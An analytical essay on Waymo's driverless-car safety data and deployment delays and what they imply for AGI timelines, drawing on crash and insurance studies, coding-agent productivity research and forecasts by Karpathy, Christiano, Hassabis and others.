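The results have been stable as the mileage has grown. In a peer-reviewed 2024 paper, Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo researchers, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their peer-reviewed 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. That paper separately compared the mix of crash types for all the companies that report to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage data. This method can't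 show how often the cars crash, but the mix it found is consistent with the earlier findings.

Insurance claims provide a separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring such cars, reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Waymo's cars are new and have better safety equipment, which could explain part of the difference, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when Swiss Re compared them with people driving recent models.

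### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo or its partners produced most of this evidence, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in a Waymo notice that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions and that the methods reflect significant attention to the differences between the two kinds of data. Waymo publishes the crash list and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but the company still influences which comparisons are made.

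Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Human drivers in the comparison had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities were similar. Most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 71% reduction in Phoenix therefore comes from the difference in human crash rates. The allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

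The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is therefore suitable for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles unimpaired drivers cover. If, for illustration, they had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

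Empty cars might also make the injury figures look better, because Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles were driven without a passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, and the lack of a passenger doesn't make a pedestrian less likely to be injured. So empty cars probably explain little of the drop in injuries.

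The comparison can't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so about three people might have died if humans had driven Waymo's distance. That is too few for a reliable comparison of deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish one.

The crash comparison also covers only the places and roads that Waymo has chosen. None of the five areas gets much snow, although adding Denver will change that. It excludes freeways, where California's regulator found the cars to be a hazard. The crash rate also doesn't include cases where a Waymo drives into a closed lane or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Still, the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver on city streets within its zones.

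### How the automation of driving arrived

Karpathy said in a 2025 interview that self-driving hadn't happened yet, but he had earlier come close to the opposite view. In a January 2024 essay, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, he defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and he used driving as an early example of how such a system might arrive. He described driving as already automated. Engineers had first automated parts of the task, such as keeping a car in its lane, and then all of it in a few places, and he expected full automation to spread from there. Waymo's service grew many times over between the essay and the interview, so his standard for what counts as self-driving must have changed.

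Waymo's history fits the essay's sequence fairly well. The public waited more than a decade for a driverless service. It then spread slowly until 2026, usually starting in a new city with invited riders in a small zone. Driving didn't become automated on any single day, which helps explain why informed people still disagree about whether it has been.

That pattern makes a missed date weak evidence that a technology will never work. Anyone who gave up on Google's cars in 2018, after Brin's five years had run out, did so less than three years before the Phoenix service opened. But Waymo survived, while Cruise, which also had paying passengers and large investors, closed. Choosing Waymo as the example after seeing which companies succeeded makes lateness look less harmful than it was for the industry as a whole.

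## How far building a driverless car resembles building AGI

Waymo's history is a useful guide to AGI timelines only if the obstacles that slowed Waymo will also slow AGI. Karpathy thinks many of them will, while Christiano and Patel have given reasons to doubt it. The evidence from the past two years is mixed.

### The cost of a mistake

Karpathy blames much of self-driving's delay on how much harm a failure can do, and thinks serious software has the same problem. Christiano had already argued in 2023 that generalizing from self-driving in this way reads too much into one example. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the main thing is to avoid a mistake in the rare hard one. He thought most jobs weren't like that. A software engineer can write tests and think the code over, but a driver makes many snap judgements with no chance to check them.

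Patel raised a similar objection with Karpathy, saying that if people make one driving mistake every seven years, a coding agent that had to match that rate would take much longer to release. But he added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would do seven years of human work in much less time. Karpathy replied that software is in some ways the harder problem, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

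Coding agents now provide a test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. Active developers averaged 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI itself increased output by a factor of about 1.5. Meanwhile, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

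The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This supports Christiano, since we would expect more reversals if software tolerated mistakes as poorly as driving does. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate doesn't capture many defects and outages. It also wouldn't capture the disaster Karpathy worries about. If one change in 100,000 leaked customers' records, about two of the 196,212 changes in the study would have caused a leak, and the reversal rate would have looked the same.

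In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code reaches users. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Only the first figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software directly. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

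The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If both have equal weight at a given stage, which is assumed here only for illustration, output is ((c⁻³ + h⁻³)/2)^(−1/3), where c is the amount of code and h is human effort, each starting at 1. Doubling the code alone then raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

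This looks like Karpathy's gap between a demonstration and a product, but fear of mistakes may not be the cause. Developers also have to decide what is worth building and find people who want it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps, so some of the extra software may have had little value.

Companies can sell coding tools that make mistakes and use the income to improve them, whereas Waymo could not sell driverless rides until its cars were very reliable. But if AGI means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work, it has to be able to do the jobs in which one mistake is ruinous. Those jobs could take as long to automate as driving did, even if most others take less time.

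### What general models provide

Patel also suggested that self-driving companies spent much of their time on problems that newer AI has largely solved. They had to build software that could see reliably and had enough common sense to understand, for example, a person waving cars down the road. Large language models, and vision-language models that also take in images, already have some of this ability. Giving such a model a new kind of work might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

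Karpathy was unsure how much the models can do without extra work, because they still make mistakes and have many gaps. But he agreed that they put more general intelligence into a single system. He added that a special-purpose task like driving may be harder in one sense, because the skill doesn't emerge from something more general that developers are already training at scale.

Waymo now uses general models, with mixed results. It has replaced many specialized models with fewer, larger ones, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini also gives the car "hints" about unusual scenes, but Waymo found such models too slow to control a car and too weak at judging space. Faster software therefore drives the car, and a separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic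 laws.

Some of Waymo's competitors, including Tesla and Wayve, are trying to rely more on a single network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". The article points out that strict safety standards also favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and that fast progress in AI could still prove the company wrong.

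Waymo cited a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash as one situation where the Gemini-trained model helps. Three months later, it issued a recall because its cars had sometimes failed to stay stopped in such situations. This supports Karpathy's doubt that common sense comes automatically.

Driving is especially hard for these models, however, because a car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer. Patel guessed that the models in cars have only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Office work can use far larger models in a data centre, and people can often wait minutes for the answer. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected that serving knowledge work at scale would also impose some limits on speed.

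Waymo's expansion also gives some support to both men's views. It entered about ten new cities in the first ten months of 2026, which fits Patel's view that a finished system can spread quickly. But it had to withdraw from freeways twice, in places where its cars already drove on ordinary streets. If moving AI into a new profession is more like adding freeways than entering a new city, each profession could need its own long effort.

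### Whether driving has to come first

Brooks argues that self-driving should arrive no later than AGI. If driving is one of the easier things people do, its slow progress suggests a longer wait for AGI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt that driving is easy. He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old, which became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so these very complicated skills feel easy to people, whereas abstract reasoning is much more recent.

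Christiano therefore thought that driving could be at least as hard for a machine as being an engineer or a scientist. He added that nobody had invented this idea to excuse the delay, because the belief that perception was the easy part had lost favor well before 2016.

Two events in November 2026 are an extreme example. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Nine days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify mathematical arguments. The day after the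 announcement, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

AI can contribute to the most difficult mathematics before it can drive everywhere, so driverless cars' trouble with traffic cones is poor evidence that AI is far from doing serious intellectual work.

A narrower version of Brooks's argument holds. If the definition of AGI includes being able to drive, AGI can't arrive before a machine that can drive. But the first such machine could be the AGI itself, so driving need not come years earlier. If the definition covers only intellectual work, a system could qualify without being able to drive. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a broader definition that includes the full range of human cognitive abilities. Those presumably include the perception and judgement a driver needs, such as understanding what a row of traffic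 cones means.

The proof is also weaker evidence for early AGI than it may seem. A computer can check a proof in Lean with near certainty, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. Driving has neither advantage, and most jobs are somewhere in between. A system could prove famous theorems and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. If AGI is defined as covering every task, whether a system qualifies depends on the tasks it does worst.

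### Inventing it and spreading it

Patel also objected that the economics differ, because Waymo has to build more cars to serve more passengers, whereas an AI company can run another copy of a model it has already trained. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

A robotaxi costs far more than extra use of an AI model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026. An average new car in the United States costs about $50,000, enough to pay for one developer's use at that rate for nearly five years, and a robotaxi also needs expensive sensors. But extra use of a model still costs money. Monthly spending per developer was only $42 in July 2025, and while it rose twentyfold, pull requests per developer rose by only about 70%.

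OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, presumably most of them on ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Waymo's public driverless service is two years older. Even if Waymo gave 700,000 rides a week, FutureSearch's upper estimate, and every ride went to a different customer, OpenAI would have about 1,700 times as many weekly users.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such numbers make AI seem to spread faster than it does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organizations adopting those products and changing how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August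 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The programming company partly fits this account, even though it had advantages such as unlimited access to the tools. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double. In older code, the gain was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Karpathy also expects obstacles from law, insurance and public opinion. Protesters in San Francisco had immobilized Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and he asked what the equivalent would be for AI.

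But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about what happens after an invention, so it bears less on when AGI will exist. AGI could exist in 2030 even if most offices took another 20 years to reorganize around it. Waymo launched a public driverless service 11 years after the project began, then took more than five years to reach ten cities. Software could spread much faster than that.

### Who is making the forecasts

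In Christiano's experience, people who worked on self-driving cars were more sceptical than outsiders, but with AGI he found the reverse. The AGI researchers he most respected, who he thought also had the best track records over the previous ten years, tended to think his 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033 was too low. Investors and the wider machine-learning community had views on AGI similar to those they had held about self-driving cars.

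If insiders know more, this is a reason to expect AGI to be less late than self-driving cars were. But Christiano asked only three engineers, and the researchers he most respects may reason as he does. Brin and Urmson were also insiders, and both made overly optimistic forecasts. People who promise dates in public often have a company to promote, and may differ from the engineers Christiano asked in private.

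More recent forecasts suggest that company leaders predict AI progress too early, but not by much. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. So did Todd, although many readers had accused him of believing company hype. Mostly, only company leaders were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

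By August, however, the website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 prominent predictions it tracks, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

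The two scorings conflict less than they appear to. AI Forecast Ledger grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At the company in the pull-request study, AI's share of code changes reached about 90% some 13 months later, roughly twice his upper estimate. That company was unusually keen on AI, so the industry as a whole probably took longer.

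Todd's result also covers a short period in which progress was fast. AGI forecasts cover a longer period and a much larger change, and in Google's case the forecasts of large changes were the least accurate.

### Applying Waymo's delay to a current forecast

In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which would mean between late 2028 and late 2029. The table shows when AGI would arrive if his forecast ran late by the same proportion as Brin's five-year forecast. It also includes Todd's range for company leaders and the Associated Press's version of Brin's forecast, which was ten years.

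| Basis for the delay | Multiply the forecast by | Years from October 2026 | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix service, from Brin's ten years | 0.8 | 1.6 to 2.4 | Mid-2028 to early 2029 |
| Phoenix service, from Brin's five years | 1.6 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2030 to 2031 |
| Ten US cities, from Brin's five years | 2.7 | 5.4 to 8.1 | 2032 to 2034 |
| Todd's range for company leaders | 1 to 3 | 2 to 9 | Late 2028 to late 2035 |

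The ratio of 1.6 is better than 2.7 for forecasting when AGI will exist, because the 2.7 includes years in which Waymo was mainly expanding a service it already had. Neither ratio is reliable, since a single case can't show how much such delays usually vary. If other technologies' ratios typically fell within a factor of two of Waymo's 1.6, the likely range for AGI's arrival would be 2028 to 2036.

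The choice of case also matters. A sample that included Cruise would have to account for forecasts that never come true. On the other hand, people remember Brin's promise because he missed its deadline. Urmson's January 2015 forecast, from the same project, came true near the early end of its range.

Multiplying also assumes that longer forecasts have proportionally longer delays, which one case can't establish. The Phoenix service came three years after Brin's deadline, and the tenth city came 8.4 years after it. Adding the first delay to Hassabis's dates gives late 2031 to late 2032, and adding the second gives 2037 to 2038.

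The strictest criterion, that nobody needs a driving licence, hasn't been met, so it can't give a latest date for AGI. The ratio so far is 2.8 and still rising. Applied to Hassabis's forecast, it puts AGI no earlier than 2032 if he meant two years, or 2035 if he meant three. If Urmson is right that self-driving cars won't be everywhere until sometime between 2049 and 2069, the same calculation puts AGI between about 2041 and 2060. But this criterion requires the technology to have replaced nearly all human drivers. The equivalent for AGI would be that hardly anyone needs to do intellectual work for a living, which could happen long after AGI exists.
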